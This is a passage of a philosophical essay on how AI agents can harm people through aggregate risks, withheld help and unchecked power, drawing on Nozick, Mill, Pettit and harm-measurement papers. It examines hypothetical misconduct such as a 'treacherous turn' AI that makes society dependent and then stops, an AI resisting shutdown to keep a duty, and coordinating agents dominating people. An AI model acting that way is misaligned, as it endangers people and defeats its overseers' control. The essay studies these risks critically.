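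The minimal standard forbids this case, but it seems to forbid far too much else. Peter Railton's *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) raises this problem for Lockean property rights. If nothing may cross a boundary without its owner's consent, then smoke from a neighbour's stove is forbidden as well as fumes from a factory. David Sobel has raised a similar objection to self-ownership, the view that people have the same rights over their bodies as owners have over things. Full protection against trivial intrusions would stop almost everyone from doing almost anything. Weaker protection is more sensible, but the strength of the right then depends on how much damage an intrusion does as well as on whose body it is.

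Libertarians have answered in different ways. Nozick would permit pollution whose benefits exceed its costs, as long as the people who benefit compensate those who suffer. For example, an airport might pay to soundproof nearby houses and compensate the owners for any remaining loss in value. Eric Mack argues that rights must leave people some elbow room, since boundaries so strict that nobody could cook dinner would defeat the freedom they were meant to protect. This is a good reason to tolerate cooking, but it doesn't settle how much diesel smoke the tenants must put up with. As with toxins, any answer will probably have to mention harm.

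Some pollution crosses no boundary. Nozick considered someone who sends all his smoke high above everyone's property and turns the sky a murky grey-green. He called this undesirable but conceded that his account of pollution did not exclude it. The minimal standard does not prohibit it either, because nobody has sole authority over the sky.

### Harm made of many small contributions

Suppose that in a town of 50,000 people, 1,000 buildings each have an agent that runs a generator. Each generator adds one in a million to every resident's yearly chance of dying. One generator causes 0.05 deaths a year on average, but all 1,000 together cause about 50 and add one in 1,000 to each resident's yearly risk. If the standard lets an agent impose a risk of up to one in 100,000 on each person, every agent complies, since each imposes only a tenth of that.

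Nozick saw this problem with risks in general. Each act may be so unlikely to hurt anyone that it causes no fear, while all of them together are frightening, and no single person is responsible for the total. Banning all these acts would be needlessly strict, because some could go ahead without ill effects. But choosing which ones to allow seems to require a central authority. He hoped some process might reach a safe total without one, and admitted that nobody had described it.

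The table applies three repairs to the generators.

| Repair | Result | What it adds to non-interference |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each agent | All 1,000 generators may run | A judgement about how much risk people must accept from others |
| Compensation | A generator may run if its owner pays the residents | A price for each harm and a duty to pay it |
| A collective limit of one in 100,000 | Ten generators may run | An authority that sets the total and shares out the permits |

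Compensation works poorly when each person's loss is small. In Nozick's example, a polluter imposes a cost of twenty cents on every person in the United States. The total is tens of millions of dollars, but nobody will sue over twenty cents. Nozick suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public and distribute the money to anyone who claimed it. AI agents could make such claims much cheaper to file, but they could also make it cheaper to run generators in 1,000 places at once.

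The collective limit is the only repair in the table that directly caps the total, and it departs furthest from the minimal standard. Under this limit, the owner of the eleventh generator must switch it off, even though it does the same thing as the other ten and his agent's own boundary rules don't require the agent to stop.

If all 1,000 agents run the same program, their developer can solve part of the problem. The developer in effect chooses for all of them, so it can assess their combined smoke before release and give the whole group one budget. This doesn't work when the agents come from many competing companies, unless the companies agree on a total budget or a government imposes one.

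### Losses through prices and competition

An agent can also leave people worse off just by buying things. Suppose the landlord's agent and others like it bid for flats and push up rents in the town by £50 a month. A thousand tenants of other landlords would together pay an extra £600,000 a year, even though no smoke enters their homes and nobody breaks a lease.

Mill accepted losses from fair competition, and Nozick held that the question of forbidding an act arises only if the act crosses the boundary of someone's rights. The minimal standard likewise permits the bidding. A good reason to permit such losses is that a baker who found a way to make cheaper bread would otherwise owe money to every other baker in town. Economists would add that the other landlords gain as much as the tenants lose, whereas nobody gains from smoke in someone's lungs.

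An AI could do much more than cause small price changes. D'Alessandro's imagined anti-natalist AI might acquire a large share of the resources that civilisation depends on and refuse to sell them at affordable prices, so that having children became unattractive.

Nozick discussed a smaller version, in which someone buys all the land around a person's house. The person inside then can't leave without trespassing, so a rule against crossing boundaries makes his position worse. Nozick didn't want the answer to depend on whether the man owned a helicopter. He dealt with the case through the Lockean proviso, his condition that property may not leave others worse off than a baseline.

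None of the fixes for pollution fits these cases without changes. A risk threshold doesn't apply, because the agent isn't putting anyone's body at risk. Requiring compensation for every price change would end most trade. A collective limit could work if it capped how much of a necessity one owner and his agents may hold, but it would restrict purchases that both sides consent to. D'Alessandro notes that many libertarians would curtail property rights when a monopolist controls a scarce vital resource, but he doubts that they have a clear principle that would prevent catastrophes and still protect a robust right of self-ownership.

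## Failing to help and positive duties

Someone who owns all the water and refuses to sell it hurts people by withholding it. The minimal standard puts few limits on withholding, because an agent that does nothing usually crosses no boundary. But suppose the landlord's agent has run the building's boiler for years and stops running it one night in January. An elderly tenant dies of cold, although the agent didn't open her door or read her letters. Whether the agent harmed her depends on the baseline used for comparison. She is no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, but much worse off than if it had heated the building as usual.

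### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this comparison into a formula. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Since "without it" can mean many things, they compare the action with a specific default action. In a simple case, the harm done by an action *a* that led to outcome *y* is

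*h* = the sum, over every outcome *y′*, of P(the default would have led to *y′*, given *a* and *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y′*) − *U*(*y*)).

*U* measures how good an outcome is for the person. The formula averages how much better off she would have been under the default, counting cases where she would have been no better off as zero.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, half of whom would have recovered without it. The default is no treatment.

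| | Recover | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment who would have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

An agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either treatment, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour the first. The agent would also favour it if its designers subtracted a penalty for expected harm from its score. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, choosing a somewhat lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%.

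Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that cannot reason about what would otherwise have happened cannot reliably avoid harm. They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. For any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes could lead the agent to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains in the new conditions. The proof assumes that the agent has at least two actions besides the default and that no action's worst outcome is better than another's best.

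For example, designers might subtract points for every death that follows treatment 2, so the agent chooses treatment 1. Suppose the disease then changes so that treatment 1 kills some patients who would have recovered, treatment 2 harms nobody, and 80% of patients still recover under either. Even after retraining, the agent keeps choosing treatment 1 because the penalty still applies to deaths that follow treatment 2.

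The theorem shows that such a change is possible, but not that it is likely. Counterfactual reasoning is also limited because nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment.

If the default is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing always scores zero harm, including in the boiler case. But Richens and colleagues allow other defaults. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives no treatment, they compare her inaction with treatment 1 and find that 30% of patients die who would have lived. A bystander has no duty of care, so they compare his inaction with itself and find no harm. The formula therefore can't show whether an AI had a duty to help, because someone has to decide that before choosing the default.

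### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. Under their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- she ends up below the default level
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Failing to act can meet both conditions. In their example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so the default is that he has none, and Batman has only failed to benefit him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher, and keeping them would harm him. Similarly, they think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects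 one.

What counts as harm under this definition also depends on which alternatives the modeller lists. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is on course to hit a stationary car in eight seconds. It steers into a fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he would have avoided both obstacles, he has a much stronger complaint. A manufacturer could therefore weaken such complaints by leaving the alert out of the car's design.

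Richens and colleagues object that if harming someone means leaving them below a default level of welfare, people who did nothing wrong can count as harming others. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have done if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as a harm, the default must be higher than Bob's welfare after being robbed. But then Alice harmed Bob too, because giving him the clubs would have kept him above the default. The objection matters more for an AI assistant with millions of users, because it could have raised almost any of them above a reasonable level of welfare and so would count as harming people constantly.

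A default can also change over time. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible results from death to a cure without side effects.

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One in six dies; the rest still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | Half are cured with side effects; half develop tuberculosis that resists strong drugs |
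| Weak antibiotics | One in six is cured without side effects; the rest develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A hospital that compared each new treatment only with its current one could switch twice and leave most patients worse off than if it had never treated them. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average welfare, which can't rank treatments in a cycle.

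One remedy is to set the default before the agent acts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes writing the default into a contract, so that an operator cannot later pick whichever one makes an action look cheapest. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids defaults by comparing any two available actions, so doing nothing has no special status.

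### Mill on inaction

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that a person may cause evil to others by inaction as well as by action, and is accountable to them either way. He wanted society to be much more cautious about compelling people to act than about stopping them from doing harm, but he thought it could rightly force them to give evidence in court and to perform easy rescues.

Scholars disagree about how duties to rescue fit Mill's harm principle. On the narrower reading, society may restrict only conduct that causes harm to others, so it can require someone to rescue a drowning child only if walking past counts as causing the child's death. On the broader reading, society may restrict anyone if doing so prevents harm, which easily justifies duties to rescue. Mark Tunick defended the narrower reading in 2024, and Saunders replied in *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*.

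Tunick relies partly on evidence Mill gave in 1870 against laws that restricted prostitutes in order to limit sexually transmitted disease. Mill objected that the laws targeted the women rather than their clients, who passed the infection on to people who had not consented to the risk. Tunick concludes that society may interfere only with the direct cause of a harm. Saunders points out that Mill said the state should examine men as well as women if it examined anyone, which would be odd if he thought society could not interfere with the women. Mill also wanted to punish policemen for being drunk on duty, although they are presumably not the direct cause of the thefts they fail to prevent.

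Saunders has the stronger argument here, but he concedes that it doesn't establish the broader reading. Mill may have required that a person play at least some part in the events that lead to a harm. Mill's example of the drunk policeman is also weak evidence for a general duty to rescue, because the policeman's duty comes from his job, and Mill would not have punished an ordinary citizen just for being drunk.

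The dispute matters less for an AI's own conduct, because requiring a machine to help restricts no person's liberty. It matters more if the AI has power over people. On the broader reading, an AI would be allowed to disable every car on a street to stop one drunk driver, even though the other drivers had done nothing wrong.

### When an AI stops running the economy

In an online discussion with Lakin, Roman Leventov described a case in which respecting boundaries would not keep people safe. An AI automates the whole economy and waits until people can no longer run civilisation without it. It then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, and they die. Leventov called this an evil "treacherous turn", meaning that an AI behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so.

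People can come to depend on an AI, and the AI can then stop helping them, without any step violating the minimal standard. People hand over the farms and power stations by choice because the AI runs them better, and nobody replaces the engineers who retire. When the AI stops running them, it touches no one's body and takes no one's property.

Suppose life scores 10 before the AI takes over, 12 while it runs everything, and 0 after it stops. Each person's loss is 10 compared with life before the takeover, or 12 compared with life under the AI.

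| What one compares the shutdown with | Loss to each person |
|---|---|
| The AI does nothing from that day on | 0 |
| The AI had never taken over | 10 |
| The AI keeps everything running | 12 |

The shutdown counts as harmless only under the baseline in the top row, which starts the comparison after people have lost the ability to manage alone. The baseline has moved, as in the tuberculosis example. An agent that compared each day's conduct with doing nothing that day would never judge any day's conduct to be wrong.

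The minimal standard might still forbid the plan as deception. If the AI always meant to stop helping but let people think otherwise, it interfered with their decision to rely on it. But this doesn't cover an AI that had no such plan and stopped because its goal changed.

Lakin replied that breaking an agreement is a kind of theft. When Alice makes Bob a promise, he plans around it, so she has in effect given him something. If she backs out in a way the agreement doesn't allow, she takes it back without his consent. An AI that promised to support people and then stopped would therefore cross their boundaries.

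Extending the standard to forbid breaking promises is reasonable, since a lease already gives a tenant claims she would not otherwise have. The extension doesn't force duties on an agent, because the agent can choose not to make promises. But it protects people only as well as the contract does. If the agreement lets either side leave on 30 days' notice, an AI can give notice and stop working a month later without taking anything people are entitled to, even though they may need ten years to train engineers to replace it.

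Lakin's reply fails if nobody promised anything. Imagine a woman who brings her bedridden neighbour his insulin every day without saying that she will continue. After a year, the pharmacy has stopped delivering to him and his family has stopped checking. If she stays at home one morning, he may die. She would be breaking no agreement, but she would be doing something wrong, because her conduct removed his other ways of getting insulin and she knows it.

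A duty based on dependence would cover both cases. An agent that knowingly makes people rely on it for something vital, and so causes their alternatives to disappear, must not stop providing it until someone else can take over. The duty is temporary, and the agent could avoid it by preserving the alternatives, for example by having human engineers still run some of the power stations.

However, this duty can conflict with people's control over the AI. If an AI must keep the electricity supply on, it has a reason to resist when its operators try to shut the AI down. The duty should therefore apply only when the AI itself would choose to stop. When an authorised person orders a shutdown, the AI should warn them what will fail and then obey, and its operators are responsible for a safe handover.

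### Which duties fit a minimal standard

The duties in these examples have different sources, and an agent can avoid most of them by not taking on the work.

| Source of the duty | Example | Can the agent avoid it from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | An agent agrees to remind a patient to take her pills | Yes, by not agreeing |
| Role | An AI monitors heart patients on a hospital ward | Yes, if its designers don't give it the job |
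| Dependence | An agent has become the only thing running a building's heating | Yes, by keeping a backup |
| Being able to help | An assistant learns that a stranger is in danger | No |

The standard can include duties that arise from promises, roles and dependence and still be minimal. These duties apply to a known group of people and a known task, and an AI that has taken on no such duties still satisfies the standard by doing nothing. They also explain why the landlord's agent may keep quiet about a housing subsidy but may not let the boiler go out.

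A general duty to rescue is different because it applies to any agent that is able to help. A person rarely comes across a drowning child, but an assistant with millions of users comes across people in trouble all day. It would need some way to rank their needs, and someone would have to decide how far to reduce service to other users in order to help them. These decisions require much of the agreement about values that the minimal standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

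The duties an agent has taken on still have to respect the side constraints. Let *D(a)* be the number of such duties the agent breaks by doing *a*. The rule becomes:

maximise *G(a)*, choosing only among actions with *V(a)* = 0 and *D(a)* = 0.

A monitoring system must raise the alarm when a patient's heart stops, but it may not read the nurses' private messages to find out who is nearby. Once *D* is added, doing nothing is no longer always permitted, so an agent can face situations in which every option is forbidden. Designers can make such situations rarer by not giving one agent duties that are likely to conflict.

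### What developers and lawmakers require

The largest developers ask more of their models than non-interference, but they don't impose a general duty to rescue. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to its general-access models. Anthropic wants these models to be ethical, which includes avoiding harmful actions, and generally to put ethics ahead of helpfulness. It asks Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but wants many limits on Claude stepping in to prevent harms nobody has asked it to address.

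*Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints Anthropic's guidance that Claude should never assume an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, and should consider whether it would cause a harm directly or only assist a person who did. Claude's constitution also contains one small positive duty that applies to every conversation. When someone's life is at risk, Claude must always refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*. Mill would have enforced this kind of easy rescue, which takes the model only a sentence.

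The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) discusses harm that an assistant might cause by making mistakes or following harmful instructions. The assistant should generally obey users and developers, except in specific categories where it must refuse or give a safer answer. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists a rule headed "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". But under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should not make itself an enforcer of law or morality, for instance by whistleblowing.

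Some American states have written a positive duty into law for companion chatbots, which are built for ongoing personal conversation. Since November 2025, New York has required their developers to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and California requires a protocol for the same purpose. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) criticises these laws for covering only explicit statements, when distress often emerges gradually. Both laws fit the idea of a role-based duty, since a company chooses to sell a companion.

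Models don't always treat inaction consistently. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 moral dilemmas, each in two versions. In one version of an example dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if asked. In the other, he will do it unless stopped. A consistent model would either ask him in the first version and not stop him in the second, or not ask him in the first and stop him in the second. On average, the models chose inaction in both versions about 30% of the time, with a range from 6% to 55%. Most of the models were small or old, and the researchers had selected dilemmas likely to produce this result. On a random sample of dilemmas, the average was about 17%.

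Lee and colleagues call this a bias, but someone who accepts side constraints could defend it, since there is no duty either to start the friend or to stop them. The defence is much weaker for advice. If a patient asks whether to have an operation, the right answer shouldn't depend on whether the hospital has already booked it.

Other researchers count failures to help as harms. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) includes a category called "physical omission", which ranges from delaying someone's non-urgent help by ten minutes to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving a person to die. Cancelling the dispatch blocks help that was already coming, so it is not really an omission, and the minimal standard could forbid it without any duty to rescue.

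### Warning the authorities

A duty to warn is the hardest positive duty to limit, because it requires an AI or its maker to act against a user. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI then contacted the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that staff had earlier discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat.

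Under the minimal standard, OpenAI's model crossed nobody's boundary, and the company was within its rights to ban the account. Many people would still say that somebody should have called the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company may disable a user's accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones, and that it balances safety against privacy and other civil liberties.

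One such case doesn't show that a duty to warn would do more good than harm. The public learns about a banned user who goes on to kill, but not about the banned users who were writing a novel or venting their anger. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant, 100 of them are planning an attack, and a detector flags 90 of those 100, along with one in 10,000 of the other users. The police would receive about 10,000 reports about harmless people and 90 about dangerous ones, and they would send armed officers to the homes of some of the harmless people.

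A duty to report violent plans would also require surveillance. To find those plans, a company would have to scan every conversation, including those about users' marriages or illnesses. Users who knew this might stop confiding in the assistant, including some it could have talked out of violence. The standard also otherwise forbids disclosing a user's words without his consent. The best justification for an exception is defence of others, since Nozick allowed force against an attacker, but that applies only if the user really is an attacker.

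Giving the AI itself a duty to prevent violence would also risk overreach. An agent with that duty could reasonably conclude that it should freeze a suspect's bank account or lock his car as well as report him. The duty would be easy to exploit too. Someone who wanted to frighten a rival could log in under the rival's name and type a few threats to make the AI report the rival to the police.

A narrower duty avoids some of these problems. The assistant would urge the user to stop and tell him where to get help. Only a human reviewer could contact the police, and only if there was an imminent threat of serious violence. This would limit false reports and give the AI no power to act on its own suspicions. It would not necessarily have prevented the Tumbler Ridge killings, because people at OpenAI reviewed that account and judged that the threat was not imminent.

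## Non-domination as a stricter standard

An AI could respect every boundary and perform every duty it had taken on, and still be able to stop whenever it chose. Republican political philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not a modern party, hold that such power makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. Philip Pettit, who has done most to develop this view, describes freedom as non-domination, where one agent dominates another if it has unchecked power to interfere with them.

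### The kindly master

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of an owner who may whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, his slaves have a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel owner. A slave who learned to read her owner's moods would also become freer as she got better at pleasing him. Republicans reject these conclusions because the slaves can do as they like only as long as their owner lets them.

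The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to a set of open doors, including doors a person does not want to go through. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak freely at election time. She speaks with his permission, so she is still subject to his will.

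In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free in a choice when no one has an "uncontrolled ability to interfere" in it. Interference includes misrepresenting an option as well as removing or penalising it, so an agent that could lie to a tenant about a date in her lease has this ability even if it always gives her the right one.

Older writers called uncontrolled power "arbitrary", which can suggest that it is random. But a slave who can predict her master perfectly is no freer for it. Philosophers have proposed two accounts of what it takes to control a power:

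- On the procedural account, effective rules that everyone concerned knows about must reliably limit it.
- On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must control it, directly or indirectly.

Pettit illustrates the democratic account with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. When she begs for a drink and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. If a company publishes strict rules for its AI and a separate program enforces them, the AI's power might count as controlled on the procedural account, but it wouldn't on the democratic account unless the people affected could get the rules changed.

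### The eyeball test

No law can protect people completely, so republicans need to decide how much protection is enough. Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. Feelings alone don't determine whether people pass the test, because a timid person may fear someone who has no power over her, and a brave slave may not fear her master.

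The test applies to a limited set of basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving around, changing jobs, and owning and trading things under accepted rules. Everyone must be able to exercise these liberties at the same time. Some people may still be much richer than others, as long as their wealth doesn't give the rest a reason to defer to them.

The eyeball test also applies to AI. Suppose an AI runs a city's payments, door locks and hospital bookings, and nobody can overrule it. A resident might reasonably hesitate to criticise it in public, even if it has never punished a critic.

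### The same AI under both standards

Suppose this AI has run the city for ten years without crossing anyone's boundary. The table compares it with other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Non-interference | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|
| The AI crosses no boundary, and nobody can overrule it | Satisfied | Violated |
| The AI crosses no boundary, and the people it affects can check, correct or remove it | Satisfied | Satisfied |
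| The AI enforces a quarantine under a law that citizens made and can contest in court | Violated | Possibly satisfied |
| The AI reads letters whenever it likes, and nobody can stop it | Violated | Violated |

The quarantine shows that non-domination is not stricter in every respect. Although it forbids a power that the minimal standard allows, it permits some boundary crossings that the minimal standard forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a community that regulates its members' lives in the smallest detail, always under known and non-arbitrary rules. Few people would want to live there, which is a reason to keep a rule against interference as well.

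The first row raises the question of whether training an AI to respect boundaries could itself count as control. A side constraint is firmer than passing kindness, but it is still part of the AI's character, and Lovett and Pettit accept that self-restraint doesn't end domination. They care about what would happen if the AI's will changed, perhaps through a fault or bad retraining. A separate gate that the AI cannot alter, like the one Ahn proposes, is a better candidate for control. Dalrymple's night watchman would fail this test however well it behaved, because nothing could overrule it.

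Outside control may also be hard to achieve if the AI is much more capable than its overseers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a superintelligent agent would have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere simply because of this gap. Legislators can check an independent central bank because they understand enough to monitor it and can change its mandate. When an institution dominates people, republican theorists recommend reforming it, but reform can't remove a gap in ability. The paper concludes that Pettit's theory was not designed to explain what contesting such an agent's decisions would mean.

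This is a serious problem for correcting an AI's individual decisions, but less so for removing the AI. A patient can dismiss a surgeon without being able to judge his technique. But she does need to know that something is wrong, and a very persuasive surgeon might convince her that nothing is.

### Carter and Kramer on probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, think it can explain what is wrong with the kindly master. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* describes their view that a person's overall freedom depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her in future. On this view, a slave is unfree because her master may well start to interfere with her. Her unfreedom therefore depends on likelihood and on contingent facts about her master, which Goldwater notes Carter and Kramer accept.

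If they are right, a reliable AI might hardly reduce anyone's freedom. Suppose a woman wants to keep her letters private. The AI that runs her city is very unlikely to try to read them but would certainly succeed if it did. Her nosy neighbour may well want to read them, but locks and the police would almost always stop him.

| | Chance of wanting to read them this year | Chance of succeeding if so | Chance of both |
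|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The neighbour | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Carter and Kramer look at the last column, where the neighbour is a hundred times as great a threat as the AI. Republicans look at the middle column. Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans ignore probability. They want protection that makes interference unlikely in every scenario where someone wants to interfere, however unlikely the scenario is. The woman has that protection against her neighbour but not against the AI.

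In his 2026 paper, Pettit replies that someone under another's power has two separate reasons to worry. The first is that the other person might interfere, which matters more the likelier it is. The second is the power itself, which remains a reason to worry however unlikely its use. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans try to reduce the master's power rather than make him a better person.

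Pettit's reply shows that the second concern is distinct, but not how much it should count. If the city's AI also prevented nearly every murder, many residents might reasonably accept its power in exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats republican freedom as one good that can conflict with others.

With AI, however, the two sides may often recommend the same precautions. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance that an AI's will changes, and we would also expect ten years of good behaviour from an AI that was waiting for a better moment. If the true chance is 1 in 100, outside controls that stop 999 attempts in 1,000 would reduce the woman's risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Carter and Kramer could support those controls purely as insurance against a bad estimate. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, gives two possible reasons why the rival definitions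 might reach the same judgements about freedom. They might pick out the same thing, or two different things that usually occur together. Either definition would justify controlling the AI, but only a republican would still object to an uncontrolled AI if someone managed to prove it reliable.

### Can anyone escape domination?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that people can achieve non-domination even among themselves. In a 2023 book, which Pettit quotes, he argues that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, everybody is always dominated. Any group of people might attack someone, and if everyone else joined in, no law could protect her. The philosopher Thomas Simpson made a similar argument earlier about the customers in a café, who could throw out a newcomer if they all decided to.

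Pettit replies by distinguishing between a power someone has now and a power someone might acquire. Lovett and Pettit use the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people who live nearby could overpower her together, but one alone could not. Even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't do it unless each knew that the other was willing and both knew of a plan, such as where and when to meet. In a healthy society, sounding out a stranger about an attack is risky, so they would probably never find out. Until they do, they don't dominate her, though they might come to.

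In a racist café, by contrast, if every white customer knows that the others would help him throw out a Black customer, they already have the power to do it, and they dominate her even if they leave her alone.

This reply works fairly well for strangers in a park, but it suggests that groups of AI agents could dominate people much more easily. Copies of one model can often predict what the others will do, and they can agree on a plan in seconds. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. Pettit adds that an agent dominates others only if it knows about its power over them, so an AI that didn't realise it could seize a city's payments wouldn't yet dominate anyone. But an AI that is good at finding things out may well discover such a power. Kolodny makes a similar point about people, that such powers are likely to come to light.

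Kolodny would replace non-domination with a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He thinks this can only happen between individual human beings, because ranking a person below a collective is "a kind of category mistake". On this view, a person presumably couldn't be inferior to an AI, but could be inferior to its owner. Kolodny also thinks inequalities of power are less objectionable when brief or easy to escape. A tenant who can move to a building without an AI agent therefore has a weaker complaint than one whose whole town uses the same system.

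### The AI, its makers and its users

Traditional republicans distinguished domination by the state from domination by private parties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With AI, domination could come from at least three sources: the system itself, the company or state that directs it, and users who use it against other people.

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies Pettit's theory to the algorithms behind social media and online advertising. He treats the algorithms and their developers as together holding unaccountable power. For example, a man secretly shopping for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window so that adverts on his other devices don't spoil the surprise. Like the slave who learns to please her master, he adjusts his behaviour before anyone interferes. Hamilton also argues that these companies are hard for national governments to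 hold accountable, because they operate across borders and develop new products faster than regulators can respond.

People disagree about whether an algorithm can itself dominate anyone. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms cannot dominate because they have no will. They think government by algorithm could even reduce domination, because officials, who may be proud, biased or hungry, would have less discretion. But they accept that an algorithm might simply pass on its creators' will. If a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan, they want citizens to have equal influence over the bank's officials so that customers can challenge its decisions.

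The claim that algorithms have no will is more plausible for a loan formula than for an AI agent. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its picture of its surroundings. An AI that plans its own attacks on computer networks seems to qualify, whether or not it is conscious.

Making an AI completely obedient affects the three dominators differently.

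| Who has the power | Example | Effect of complete obedience |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | It runs a city's payments and nobody can overrule it | Removes the power, if people could stop the AI even after it ceased to obey |
| The company or state | It can order every copy to freeze a critic's account | Strengthens the power, because no employee has to agree |
| A user | A landlord can have his agent watch a tenant | Strengthens the power, unless the company blocks the request |

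Rulers have always depended on other people's cooperation. A president who wants to arrest his opponents may need 10,000 police officers, and some of them will refuse or warn the victims. If he could use 10,000 obedient AI agents instead, he would not need anyone's agreement. Lovett and Pettit rely on the public as the last check on a government that turns against democracy, which they say works only if protesters can expect others to support them. Obedient agents would weaken this check, because soldiers and clerks could no longer join the protest by refusing to work.

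Users can gain power for a shorter time. Lovett and Pettit describe a mugger who finds a woman alone in a park at night and dominates her only while they are both there. Someone who rents an obedient hacking agent for an evening has similar power over every neighbour with a weak password.

The minimal standard gives people some protection from companies and users, because it binds the AI whatever its owner orders. But the company that trained the AI to refuse can usually retrain it to comply, so people are still subject to the company's power. If nobody could retrain the AI, its makers could no longer turn it against people, but nobody could correct its mistakes either, and the AI itself would dominate people.

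Adjusting an AI's obedience therefore can't remove all three dominators. Removing them also means dividing control over the AI, for example by requiring a company, a regulator and a court to agree before anyone weakens its constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three republican requirements for officials with discretion: the officials must give public reasons for their decisions, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections. For the landlord's agent, this would mean a tenant could challenge its decisions before someone the landlord doesn't employ.

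### Measuring people's power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose giving an AI the goal of increasing people's power. The AI considers many goals that a person might have, without trying to learn which ones she actually has. It estimates how likely she would be to reach each goal if she tried, allowing for her mistakes, other people's behaviour and the AI's own behaviour.

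Write *V* for the probability of reaching a particular goal. In the version they tested, a person's power is

*W* = log₂ *X*, where *X* is the sum of *V*² over all her possible goals.

Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more.

| What the person can do | *X* | Power *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes | 4 × (½)² = 1 | 0 bits |
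| Choose among eight certain outcomes | 8 | 3 bits |

To combine several people's power, the AI adds up 1/*X* for each of them and tries to keep the total low. Since 1/*X* changes most when *X* is small, an extra option lowers the total more when it goes to someone who has few. A further adjustment discourages the AI from trading power at one time for power at another.

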